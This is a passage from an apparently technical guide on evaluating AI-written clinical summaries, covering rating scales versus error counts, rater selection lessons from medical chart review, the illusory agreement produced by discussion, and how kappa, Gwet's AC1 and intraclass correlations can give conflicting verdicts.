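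Palm and colleagues report mostly high agreement, but they use a lenient measure, rWG, which compares the variance between raters' scores with the variance that random scoring would produce. On a five-point scale, two raters who always differ by one point get an rWG of 0.75, and Palm and colleagues count anything above 0.7 as high. Wrenn and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.19 for the adapted PDQI for transfer calls, which also had high average scores. Kappas in Palm and colleagues' study could be equally poor, even with high averages and an rWG above 0.7.

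*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared a rating form with an error count. The researchers played recordings of eight simulated consultations to seven commercial AI scribes, and one doctor scored the notes on a ten-item version of the PDQI. The researchers also listed every omission, inaccuracy and hallucination, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Five of the seven products had median PDQI scores of at least 45.5 out of 50, but none produced notes entirely free of errors. The total PDQI score correlated only weakly with the severity of the errors, while the accuracy item alone correlated more strongly. Including items about organization and style apparently made the total a weaker measure of errors.

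### When a scale is enough and when to count

A global scale suits qualities that can't be counted, such as a summary's organization or readability. It also works reasonably well for comparing two versions of a summary if the same raters score both. One of Palm and colleagues' cardiologists was a "hard grader" who consistently gave lower scores than the others. This hardly affected the comparison between AI and physician notes, because the same cardiologist scored both, but it made comparisons between specialties unreliable.

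The choice of raters can affect scores even for qualities such as organization and brevity. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists scored AI notes lower for succinctness than physicians did, perhaps because the psychologists wanted more of the patient's story. An evaluator should compare scores for these qualities only among people who will use the summaries in similar ways.

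A rating scale is not enough to decide whether a product is safe to use. Draper and colleagues point out that the PDQI has no validated threshold for clinical acceptability, so a hospital can't conclude from an average score of 4.5 that the summaries are safe. The hospital needs to know how many summaries contain a fabrication or a critical omission, and how much harm those errors could do.

Counting errors need not take long. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a short form from UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system. The form has four questions about an AI-drafted note:

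- Does it include something from the visit that is inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person?
- Does it omit something the physician would have included?
- Does it contain something nobody discussed?
- Does it contain or leave out anything that could lead to unfair treatment?

For each "yes", the physician rates the possible harm from 0 to 5. Physicians trying out an AI scribe assessed 356 notes from their own visits and took a median of 38 seconds per note to enter their answers, excluding reading time. Their answers provided error rates that the PDQI-9 would not have. They reported omissions in 18% of notes and hallucinations in 11.5%, and 19 notes (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5 for severity.

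The form records whether each type of error occurred but not how often, so five hallucinations in one note count once. Only one physician assessed each note, so the study has no data on how often a second would have agreed. Simple questions don't guarantee agreement. When the two Melbourne raters answered yes or no to whether each note had any errors or omissions, they gave the same answer for only 55% of notes. If each had answered "yes" for about 43% of notes, roughly the share with reported omissions, they would have agreed on 51% by chance alone. An error count also depends on how thoroughly raters search, so raters should still cite a passage for each fabrication and work from an agreed list of essential facts.

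#### The trouble with totals

Turning error counts back into a single score, as evaluators are often tempted to do, can give the same score to notes with very different errors. Taylor and colleagues gave each of the four error types up to one point, subtracted 0.2 points for each step of severity, and added the results. A note with one hallucination of the highest severity and no other errors then gets 3 out of 4, the same as a note with one error of each type, three of them mild and the fourth one step more severe.

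Draper and colleagues avoided this by making the penalty rise steeply with severity. An error of average severity *w* adds *e*ʷ − *e* to the score, where *e* is about 2.72. An error of severity 4 adds 51.9 points and one of severity 2 adds 4.67, so about eleven minor errors equal one serious one. This seems closer to how most doctors think about harm, though nobody has shown that eleven is the right number.

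Weights can be odd even when they come from a survey of doctors. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) weights each item on a 12-item form by how important the recipients of discharge summaries considered it, divided by how much their opinions varied. Spelling and grammar received 7.5% of the total weight, and medication received 8.2%. Doctors presumably don't consider a misspelled word nearly as bad as a wrong drug, but they may have agreed more about spelling, which would raise its weight.

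It is safer to report how many summaries have at least one serious fabrication and how many have at least one critical omission, and to report scores for organization, clarity and brevity separately. Draper and colleagues also recommend using both counts and scores. If raters have counted the errors, scores for accuracy and thoroughness add little, so the evaluator can leave them off the form.

### Writing an anchor for each score

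Evaluators who don't have time to count errors will need a scale for accuracy and thoroughness. The scale should have an anchor for every score, because raters interpret general terms differently. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) reports that four physicians rating AI health summaries agreed no better than chance on whether a summary was "justifiable" (ICC = −0.088), and attributes this to each physician having their own threshold for justifiable reasoning. Anchors can give raters a shared threshold.

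Item definitions alone may not be enough for raters to agree. Bentheim and colleagues gave five physicians definitions and scoring instructions but no training. The physicians' average scores for the same 20 discharge summaries ranged from 75% to 87%. Their agreement was 0.45 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.76 by Gwet's AC2. For language and clarity, the coefficients were even further apart, at 0.02 and 0.88, because most scores were close to the maximum. Bentheim and colleagues suggest more specific anchors and calibration with examples. Defining the top score so that few summaries can meet it would also help spread the scores out.

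Good anchors describe something a rater can point to, and every possible summary fits exactly one of them. The following set meets both requirements for accuracy and thoroughness, and leaves no gap between scores of 3 and 2.

| Score | Accurate | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No unsupported claims | No essential or useful facts missing |
| 4 | Unsupported claims, but none that could change care | Useful facts missing, but no essential ones |
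| 3 | One unsupported claim that could change care | One essential fact missing |
| 2 | Two such claims | Two essential facts missing |
| 1 | Three or more such claims | Three or more essential facts missing |

On the rating form, "essential" should refer to a list that clinicians made before they saw the summary. Deciding whether a claim "could change care" still requires judgement, so raters should name the decision it might affect. The form should also state whether an inference counts as unsupported and how to handle mistakes copied from the record.

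Every item needs a "cannot judge" option. Without one, raters who cannot judge an item will improvise a substitute, like the Melbourne rater who gave every note a 4 for accuracy. Raters don't seem to overuse the option. Bentheim and colleagues' physicians marked only 15 of 1,200 possible ratings as not applicable.

Before the evaluation, two raters should try the anchors on several summaries of varying quality and write down the errors behind each score. If they list the same errors but choose different scores, the anchors need rewriting. If they list different errors, they need more time with the source or clearer rules about what counts as an error, and rewording the anchors won't help.

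## Choosing raters: what physician chart review shows

Even with a good form, the evaluator has to decide who should fill it in, how many people should rate each summary, and whether they should discuss their answers. Few studies of AI summaries have compared these options, but chart review researchers have done so for decades, mostly while trying to count patients harmed by medical care.

### The Harvard method

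The best-known method comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) describe in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*. The study examined 30,121 records of patients who left New York hospitals in 1984. Its aim was to count adverse events, meaning injuries that were caused by care rather than disease and that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

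Trained nurses and medical-records analysts first screened every record against a list of explicit criteria. Physicians, mostly internists or surgeons, then reviewed 7,743 of the records that met at least one criterion. Two of them independently read each record, rated their confidence that care had caused an injury, and judged whether negligence was involved. A case counted as an adverse event if their average confidence was at least 4 on a six-point scale, and a supervising physician settled disagreements about whether one had occurred.

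This arrangement saves physicians' time for questions that need their judgement, but physicians never see a record that the screeners wrongly pass over. Supervisors rescreened a sample and found that the first screening had a sensitivity of 89%.

A separate team repeated the physicians' reviews at two hospitals to measure reliability. The two sets of reviews agreed on adverse events for 89% of records (kappa 0.61) and on negligence for 93% (kappa 0.24). Kappa was lower for negligence because negligence was rare. These figures imply that reviewers would have agreed about it 91% of the time by chance.

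The Global Trigger Tool is a quicker method with the same two stages. Nurses or pharmacists spend up to 20 minutes per record looking for about 50 warning signs, and a physician confirms or rejects the harms they find. Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement of patient safety*, combined the results of 24 studies and found a pooled kappa of 0.65 for the Global Trigger Tool and 0.55 for the Harvard method. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The pooled kappa was 0.48 for whether an adverse event was preventable, which reviewers routinely judge only in the Harvard method.

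Individual physicians vary widely around these averages. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) examined 7,533 pairs of independent reviews by 127 physicians in New York. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases, but there was extreme disagreement in 971. Even after adjustment for the records each physician had received, the share of records in which a physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%.

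Given that range, if one physician rates all of AI product A's summaries and another rates all of product B's, a fourfold difference in error rates could come entirely from how the two physicians rate.

### What raises agreement

Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues also checked whether agreement varied with the number of reviewers in a study and the length of their training.

| Group of studies | Number of studies | Pooled kappa |
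|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 reviewers | 7 | 0.80 |
| 6 to 20 reviewers | 7 | 0.52 |
| More than 20 reviewers | 6 | 0.54 |
| Less than one day of training | 4 | 0.53 |
| One day | 4 | 0.56 |
| More than one day | 5 | 0.57 |

Small groups agreed much better than groups of 6 to 20 (p = 0.006), although they had a median of only 6 hours of training, compared with 16 hours for the larger groups. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues suggest that people who work closely together develop a common way of reviewing. But that common way can be wrong, and they found no study that compared either method with an independent measure of harm, such as autopsies or direct observation.

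The figures for training are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only 13 studies and researchers with a harder task may have trained their reviewers longer. A fair test would randomly assign reviewers to different amounts of training. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, looked at 23 studies of preventable deaths and found no data on how training or the choice of reviewers affected reliability. Training doesn't guarantee agreement. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, reports only moderate reliability despite training, a standard form and access to expert advice.

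Evidence on reviewer experience is mixed. In the New York study, physicians who had reviewed more records tended to agree more. In the 2016 systematic review, the studies with the fewest records per reviewer had the highest kappa, though that difference could also be due to chance.

Explicit criteria have better support. In *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010), doctors, nurses, other clinically trained staff, and audit staff without clinical training reviewed the care of patients with heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) at nine English hospitals. Each reviewer gave an overall rating based on their own judgement and also applied a list of criteria.

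| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Same type of staff, written criteria | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| Same type of staff, own judgement | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| Different types of staff, rating overall care | 0.24 to 0.43 |

Audit staff mostly reported facts from the record, nurses commented on the process of care, and doctors focused on technical aspects and judged the quality of care more openly. Hutchinson and colleagues think the groups may have been rating different things. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) similarly found that geriatricians and nurse practitioners differed systematically in how they rated the management of frail older adults' care.

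A mixed panel may therefore have low agreement even if all its members are careful. Low agreement would be a poor reason to exclude nurses if nurses will read the summaries. It is better to analyse each profession's ratings separately before combining them, because an average could hide that a summary works for doctors but not nurses.

### Reliability also depends on the records

The same raters can have high reliability on one set of records and low reliability on another. Reliability compares the real differences between records with all the variation in the ratings:

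reliability of one rating = *C* / (*C* + *R* + *E*),

where *C* is the variance between records, *R* is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and *E* is the remaining variance. *E* includes lapses of attention and disagreements about particular records.

In their study of British and American hospital deaths, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated these shares for five-point ratings of preventability. In the British sample, differences between cases made up 27% of the variance, differences in raters' strictness 14%, and the remainder 58%. A single rating therefore had a reliability of 0.27. Removing every difference in strictness would have raised this only to about 0.32, or 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.58).

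Reliability can rise without the raters improving. In *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), 12 reviewers carried out 496 reviews of 70 patients' records. A single review of the quality of care had a reliability of 0.16 to 0.26 for COPD and a group of acute conditions, and 0.46 for diabetes and hypertension. Hofer and colleagues attribute the higher figure to larger differences in quality of care between patients, not to less noise or reviewer bias.

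According to the formula, if *R* and *E* were the same for all the conditions, the variance in true quality of care would have to be about 2.4 times as large for diabetes and hypertension as for conditions with a reliability of 0.26, and 4.5 times as large as for those with a reliability of 0.16. Doctors have better evidence about how to treat diabetes and hypertension, which may have made good and poor care easier to tell apart.

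The deliberately bad summaries in the PDSQI-9 validation probably raised reliability in the same way. A hospital's pilot should therefore use summaries similar to the ones raters will score in the main evaluation.

### Discussion can create an illusion of agreement

Having two physicians review each case and discuss their differences apparently did not improve a Dutch national study of adverse events, although the researchers expected it to. Evaluators often use the same method to rate AI summaries, since the discussion should catch oversights.

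In *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2009), two physicians independently reviewed each of 4,272 records. Their kappa for adverse events was 0.64 before any discussion. When they disagreed, they tried to reach a consensus, and a third reviewer decided if they couldn't. A second pair repeated the whole process for 119 records, and the two pairs' final answers had a kappa of only 0.25. With so few records, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, but even 0.45 is well below the 0.64 within pairs.

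Discussion produced more findings. According to an earlier abstract by Zegers and colleagues (2008), the two sets of physicians separately found 592 and 621 adverse events, and the total after the consensus procedure was 663. Some of the additions were probably real events that one physician had overlooked. The low agreement between pairs suggests that other additions depended on which physicians took part in the discussion.

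#### The experiment with 13 physicians

An experiment published in 2000 measured the effect of discussion more directly. Thirteen board-certified physicians completed 741 reviews of 95 hospital records. All the patients had suffered severe adverse events related to abnormal laboratory results, such as kidney failure, dangerous potassium levels or digoxin poisoning. The physicians independently rated how far medical care had caused the event and the quality of the care before it. They then met in pairs, discussed their differences, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

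The researchers calculated reliability both within pairs and across them. The figures across pairs compare physicians who had taken part in different discussions.

| Rating | Within pairs, before | Within pairs, after | Across pairs, before | Across pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the abnormality | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

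Discussion moved the partners in each pair towards each other without moving them much towards the other physicians. A physician who discussed the same record with a different colleague would often have reached a different answer. Discussion therefore seemed to work very well when agreement was measured only within pairs, but the researchers called this improvement illusory.

Partners agreed with each other more than other physicians did, even before they discussed a record. The researchers think people who work in pairs learn to be consistent with each other. This may also explain why small groups did so well in the 2016 systematic review.

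Simply averaging the partners' first ratings would have worked about as well as discussion. If *w* is the reliability within pairs and *a* the reliability across them, and all ratings have the same variance, the reliability of a pair's average is

2*a* / (1 + *w*).

For the cause of the abnormality, this gives 0.72 / 1.46 = 0.49 before discussion and 0.80 / 1.71 = 0.47 after. For the quality of care, it gives 0.21 before and 0.22 after. The meetings added almost nothing beyond what the evaluator could have got by averaging two ratings.

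Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, report a more favourable result. A Dutch hospital committee of nine specialists, at least four of whom attended each meeting, judged 50 old cases again without seeing its earlier decisions. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred, but 0.32 for whether it was preventable. The committee discussed every case both times, so discussion can evidently produce repeatable answers. But as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, the same people took part in both rounds. The agreement could therefore reflect the committee's own habits, and another hospital's committee might still disagree with it.

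#### What this means for answer keys

Researchers often use the result of such discussions as the answer key for testing an AI system. If two physicians agree on every label after a meeting, the key will look certain, but another pair might have produced a different one. The same model could then score 90% on the first key and much lower on the second.

Agreement after discussion therefore doesn't measure reliability. Researchers should report agreement between the original, independent ratings, and keep those ratings so readers can see which labels the raters disagreed on at first. They can estimate the reliability of the finished key only by having a separate panel make a second key for some of the same summaries.

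The physicians in the 2000 experiment cleared up factual discrepancies in their discussions, but their ratings hardly became more reliable across pairs. Most of their remaining disagreement was probably about judgement. Discussion may help more when a passage from the record can settle the dispute. It therefore seems best for raters to exchange passages and then decide again separately, without trying to persuade each other.

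### How many raters are enough

If raters work independently, averaging their scores cancels out some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the effect. If one rating has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.35. With eight raters, the average has a reliability of

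(8 × 0.35) / (1 + 7 × 0.35) = 2.80 / 3.45 = 0.81.

With 17 raters, it is 5.95 / 6.60 = 0.90. To find the number of raters needed for a target reliability *T*, the evaluator can rearrange the formula and round up:

*k* = *T*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *T*)).

| Reliability of one rating | Raters needed for 0.7 | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
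| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The 2019 review of preventable deaths gives the same numbers. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues took 0.35 as a representative reliability for one review and concluded that each case would need 8 reviewers for a reliability of 0.8 and 17 for 0.9. A reliability of 0.9 is often recommended for decisions with serious consequences, but few hospitals would pay for 17 physicians to read one chart.

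The formula also works reasonably well for AI summaries. The physicians who used the PDSQI-9 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.394 for accuracy. If that is roughly the reliability of one rating, the average of five raters should reach 0.76, close to the study's figure of 0.79. By the same estimate, a hospital that wants a reliability of 0.8 would need seven raters.

Spearman–Brown assumes the raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. If they have discussed the summary, or all read the same misleading note, the formula will overestimate reliability. It also doesn't predict validity.

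#### Judging one summary or a whole product

These numbers apply to judgements about individual summaries. An evaluator who only wants a product's average score can have fewer people rate each summary, because errors also average out across summaries. But if one person does all the rating, that person's strictness or leniency won't average out.

Suppose the evaluator can afford 100 ratings, each of a different summary, and divides them equally among *k* raters. Using the variances from the earlier formula, the variance of the average score is

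*C*/100 + *R*/*k* + *E*/100.

With the variance shares from the British study of deaths, the error variance is 0.149 for one rater and 0.023 for ten. Dividing the same number of ratings among ten raters instead of one therefore reduces the typical error by about 60%, almost entirely by averaging out differences in how strict the raters are.

This is compatible with the finding that small groups agree better, because a group of three can agree closely and still be much stricter than most physicians, which would make the product's error rate look too high. A small group works well for comparing two products if everyone rates both. To estimate an error rate that reflects physicians in general, it is safer to use more raters and give some summaries to several of them, so that differences in strictness are visible.

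### Which lessons carry over to AI summaries

Much of this research concerns questions that are harder than checking a summary. To decide whether a death was preventable, a physician has to imagine what would have happened with better care, whereas a rater can check whether the record mentions a penicillin allergy by reading it. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues point out that imagining such alternatives is notoriously difficult, and that physicians judge care more harshly when they know the patient did badly.

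The chart review studies suggest that reviewers agree more when the questions are more factual. Reviewers agreed more about whether harm had occurred than about negligence or preventability, and more when they had written criteria. In the 1996 New York study, they agreed most about wound infections and least about harm from a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment. An infection is usually recorded in the notes, but to identify a missed diagnosis, reviewers must judge what a good doctor would have considered. Similarly, a fabrication appears in the summary, but to identify an omission, raters must judge what the summary should have included.

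But even factual questions are difficult when the answer could be anywhere in a long record. *Validity and reliability of a medical record review method* (2018) tested how well clinicians could find safety incidents that occurred as patients moved between general practice and hospital. They found only 43 (22%) of the 194 objectively identifiable incidents, and reported between 3 and 28 incidents per 50 records. Because they missed so many, differences of opinion can't fully explain the low agreement in that study.

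It helps to separate the tasks that make up an evaluation, because each resembles a different part of chart review.

| Task for the rater | Closest task in chart review | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a quoted passage supports a claim | Applying written criteria | Agreement can be good, even without physicians |
| Search the whole record for support | Searching for safety incidents | One reader may miss a lot, so a second should search separately |
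| Decide whether a missing fact matters | Judging the quality of care | Use several people who will read such summaries |
| Predict whether an error could harm the patient | Judging preventability | Expect low agreement, and average several ratings |

The reliability figures shouldn't be reused for other tasks. A hospital that assumes 0.35 for every task will recruit too many raters for the simple ones and perhaps too few for predictions of harm. Matching text may not be easy, since VeriFact's clinicians were rarely unanimous about which claims the record failed to support.

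The findings about strictness and discussion are more likely to apply to AI summaries, because they don't seem specific to adverse events and raters of AI notes also include "hard graders". But nobody appears to have repeated the 2000 experiment with AI summaries, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Knowing the outcome could bias omission ratings too. A rater who knows that the patient later had a stroke may rate a missing blood pressure reading as critical, although it seemed minor when the model wrote the summary. Raters should not see anything added to the record after the cut-off time.

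### Recruiting and organizing the raters

The number of raters should depend on the task. To check for fabrications, two raters can search the record independently, and a third can check the claims on which they disagree. For importance and harm, the evaluator should run a pilot with at least three raters, estimate the reliability of a single rating, and use the Spearman–Brown table to find how many raters are needed. If the budget doesn't cover that many, the evaluator can still report an average for the product but should avoid strong conclusions about individual summaries.

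Trained nurses or audit staff can look for passages and apply explicit rules instead of physicians, as the screeners did in New York. People from the specialty and profession that will use the summary should judge importance. Many chart review studies used general physicians with specialists available to advise them, which would also suit an evaluation that covers a whole hospital.

A day of training with practice cases is a reasonable start. Most of it should cover the rules for inference, contradictory notes and missing information, since this is where raters can misunderstand the task. The chart review studies show no clear benefit from longer training, so the money may be better spent on more raters. During the evaluation, the evaluator should also compare how often each rater flags errors. If one flags four times as many as another on similar summaries, it is worth finding out why before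 the ratings are complete.

Raters should come from outside the company that built the product and, if possible, outside the hospital that plans to buy it. All 23 studies of preventable deaths used reviewers from outside the hospitals under review. Assigning summaries at random prevents a strict rater from getting all the difficult cases. A rater who sees summaries from both products should not know which product each one came from.

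Raters also need to be independent. Each should submit a rating before seeing anyone else's, and the evaluator should keep that original rating even if the rater later changes it. If a panel produces the final labels, a second panel that has had no contact with the first should label a random sample of the same summaries. The sample needs to be fairly large, because the Dutch check of 119 records was compatible with a wide range of results.

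## Measuring how far the raters agree

After collecting independent ratings, the evaluator has to choose a statistic to describe how far the raters agree. When errors are rare, this choice can determine the conclusion, because the same ratings may show poor agreement on one coefficient and excellent agreement on another.

### How one table gives opposite verdicts

Suppose two physicians check the same 100 claims from AI summaries and label each claim as supported or fabricated.

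| | Second physician: supported | Second physician: fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: supported | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First physician: fabricated | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92% of the claims. Because each physician called 94% of them supported, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7%. That leaves little room for kappa to register anything better than chance:

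κ = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form, but its chance term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of claims that the physicians called supported. Here the term is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so

AC1 = (0.920 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

Neither coefficient shows how often the physicians flagged the same claim. The F1 from the comparison of clinicians in *CARE* does, because it leaves out the 90 claims that both accepted:

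agreement on fabrications = (2 × 2) / (6 + 6) = 33%.

The physicians raised 12 flags between them, and only 4 of those had a match. When one physician calls a claim fabricated, there is thus a one-in-three chance that the other did too. The same calculation for supported claims gives 96%. (VeriFact's percentages for statements that at least one clinician flagged have a different denominator, and would give 2 out of 10 here.)

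A vendor could truthfully report an AC1 of 0.91 and a critic a kappa of 0.29 for the same ratings. The confusion gets worse if they translate the numbers into words. Many researchers use a scale by Landis and Koch, on which a kappa of 0.29 is "fair" and anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect". Geijer and colleagues warn against applying that scale to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

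### The case against kappa

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them. Yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which indicates agreement worse than chance. Gwet regards this as a paradox, since one would expect raters who agree so often to be reliable.

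The more serious objection is that kappa changes with the frequency of errors even when the raters stay the same. Suppose two raters work independently, and each correctly labels a share *q* of both the real fabrications and the supported claims. If a share *P* of the claims are fabrications, Gwet's formula for kappa simplifies to

κ = (2*q* − 1)²*P*(1 − *P*) / [(2*q* − 1)²*P*(1 − *P*) + *q*(1 − *q*)].

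Two raters who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of claims, however common fabrications are. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the claims are fabrications, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. As AI products fabricate less, the same physicians will therefore appear to get worse at finding fabrications. An evaluator can't learn anything about the raters by comparing the kappa from an error-ridden 2023 product with the kappa from a good 2026 one.

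Critics of kappa can overstate their case, though. When only 1% of claims are fabrications, each of these raters would flag about 59 claims in 1,000, and only 9 or 10 of those would be real fabrications. The low kappa correctly reflects that a single flag is weak evidence of a fabrication, even from a competent rater. Gwet's own example is also less paradoxical than it looks, because the two raters never used the rare label for the same person. One used it for two people and the other for five. If that label had been "fabricated", most hospitals would not call those raters reliable.

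### The case against AC1

Gwet's chance term comes from a model of guessing. Two raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and a guess between two labels produces agreement half the time. Gwet estimates the probability that at least one rater guessed as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 if every claim gets the same label and 1 if the labels divide evenly. Multiplying this by one-half gives the chance term, 2*p*(1 − *p*). Using it for the 100 claims means assuming that at least one physician guessed on about 23% of them.

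AC1's estimate of chance agreement treats an even split of labels as a sign of guessing, although perfect raters would also split their labels evenly if half the claims were fabrications. Gwet argues that AC1 estimates true reliability very well when the trait is rare or nearly universal, as fabrications usually are.

But the model also assumes that someone who guesses is equally likely to choose either label. Gwet acknowledges that this may not always hold, and it seems especially doubtful here, since a tired physician who stops checking the record probably accepts nearly every claim. Suppose both physicians flag six claims in every hundred at random, without opening the record. They will agree on about 88.7% of the claims, and their kappa will be 0. Their AC1 will be 0.87, not far below the 0.91 of the physicians in the example.

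The next table keeps percent agreement at 92%, with eight claims split evenly, and changes only how many fabrications the physicians both flag.

| Both say "supported" | Both say "fabricated" | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 90 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 82 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 71% |
| 46 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |

AC1 is highest in the top row, where the physicians never flag the same claim. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise describes AC1 as very close to percent agreement when raters agree only on the common label. AC1's chance term can't exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, so raters who agree on 92% of claims will have an AC1 of at least 0.84, whichever labels they agree on. For rare errors, AC1 adds very little to percent agreement, and a high value is weak evidence that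 any of the raters can find a fabrication.

It therefore seems best to report agreement on the rare label separately, whichever coefficient is reported with it. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly recommends calculating and checking the value for each category when using a kappa-like measure with many categories.

Agreement on fabrications also falls as errors become rarer, as it did in the *CARE* comparison, but it is easy to understand as the chance that a second rater would confirm a flag.

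### One rater or the average of many

The usual statistic for scores is the intraclass correlation, which ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark describe as reflecting how well ratings differentiate between subjects (here, the summaries). It is therefore low when all the summaries are about equally good.

It also depends on how many raters it describes. With the variances from the chart review formula, the reliability of the average of *k* raters who all score every summary is

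ICC for the average = *C* / (*C* + (*R* + *E*)/*k*).

As the group size *k* grows, the error shrinks towards zero while *C*, the real differences between summaries, stays the same. A large enough group can therefore reach an ICC above 0.9 even if each member's ratings are mostly noise.

Researchers also have to decide whether differences in raters' strictness count as error. They can reasonably leave out *R*, the variance from strictness, if they only want to rank summaries and the same people rate all of them, but they should include it if a 4 from one physician has to mean the same as a 4 from another.

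These choices can affect the ICC more than the raters do. *Krippendorff's Alpha*, an online guide to agreement statistics, includes an example with six subjects and four raters. The ICC for the raters' average is 0.62 if differences in the raters' strictness count as error and 0.91 if they don't. The Spearman–Brown formula converts these to 0.29 and 0.71 for a single rater. All four values come from the same 24 scores, so if a paper reports "ICC = 0.91" without naming the form, readers can't tell which kind of agreement it measured.

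### A high ICC and a low kappa in Belgium

The Belgian study behind the vitamin D dispute shows how much this can matter. Each of the 31 clinicians rated 30 summaries. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout, such as whether a requested section was present, and 33 questions about whether the content was correct and complete. They also gave it an overall score from 1 to 4.

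Deschepper and colleagues report an ICC of 0.945 for all the layout and content questions together, but when they compared the clinicians two at a time on the same questions, the median kappa was only 0.36, and pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.56. They also calculated Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, for each type of answer on the content questions. It was 0.198 for missing information and 0.235 for hallucinations.

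They attribute the gap between the ICC and kappa partly to skewed answers. The clinicians answered "yes" to 88% of the layout questions, and this imbalance lowers kappa. They argue that the ICC stays high because it depends on the variance between items, not on how evenly people use the two answers.

Skew lowers kappa, but it doesn't explain the gap between the ICC and kappa well. The answers to the content questions were more balanced, with 78% "yes", yet the gap was even wider, with an ICC of 0.908 and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.240 for the answer that the content was correct. The most lopsided answers were about the layout of the conclusion, at 97.8% "yes". If skew kept the ICC high, this section should have had one of the highest values, but it had the lowest of any section, at 0.654, even though the clinicians hardly ever disagreed.

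A simpler explanation is that the ICC describes the average of all 31 clinicians, while kappa compares individuals. The article's text doesn't state which form of ICC the researchers used, so this is an inference, but it is easy to test. If *r*ₖ is the reliability of the average of *k* raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one rater as

*r* = *r*ₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*r*ₖ).

For all questions together, that is 0.945 / (31 − 30 × 0.945) = 0.36, the same as the median kappa.

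| What the clinicians rated | Reported ICC | Implied ICC for one clinician | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and content questions together | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.36 (median of all pairs) |
| Content questions, yes or no | 0.908 | 0.24 | 0.24 (Fleiss, for "correct") |
| Layout questions | 0.961 | 0.44 | Not reported separately |
| Overall score | 0.776 | 0.10 | Not reported |

The intervals also match, which makes it less likely that the two earlier matches are a coincidence. The 95% interval for the content ICC, 0.899 to 0.916, converts to 0.22 to 0.26 for one clinician, the same as the reported interval for Fleiss's kappa. For yes-or-no answers, a one-rater ICC and Fleiss's kappa are nearly the same quantity, so we would expect this match if the published ICC describes the clinicians' average rating. The statistics would then not conflict, and skew would not be needed to explain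 the difference between them.

A panel of 31 clinicians can produce very stable answers about content, but few hospitals will convene a panel that large. By the same formula, three clinicians would reach a reliability of only about 0.49.

The inference also casts doubt on Deschepper and colleagues' suggestion that the clinicians shared similar global impressions and differed mainly on individual items. If the inference is right, one clinician's overall score had a reliability of about 0.10, lower than that of the individual answers. That may not be the clinicians' fault. A single model wrote all the summaries from a single prompt, and nearly 70% of the overall scores were "good" or "very good", so there may have been few real differences in quality to detect. A higher ICC was easier to reach on the individual items because some questions were plainly harder for GPT-4o than others.

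The study's "consensus" percentages also need careful reading. The median content question had 83.9% consensus, which apparently means that 26 of the 31 clinicians gave the majority answer. With a 26 to 5 split, only 72% of the possible pairs of clinicians agree. Consensus measured this way also can't fall below 52%, because one answer always gets at least 16 votes. The median for content questions about medication, 69.4%, is therefore closer to an even split than it first appears.

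### When nearly every answer is the same

Three other studies of AI summaries each report agreement differently, and in all three most answers about accuracy were nearly identical.

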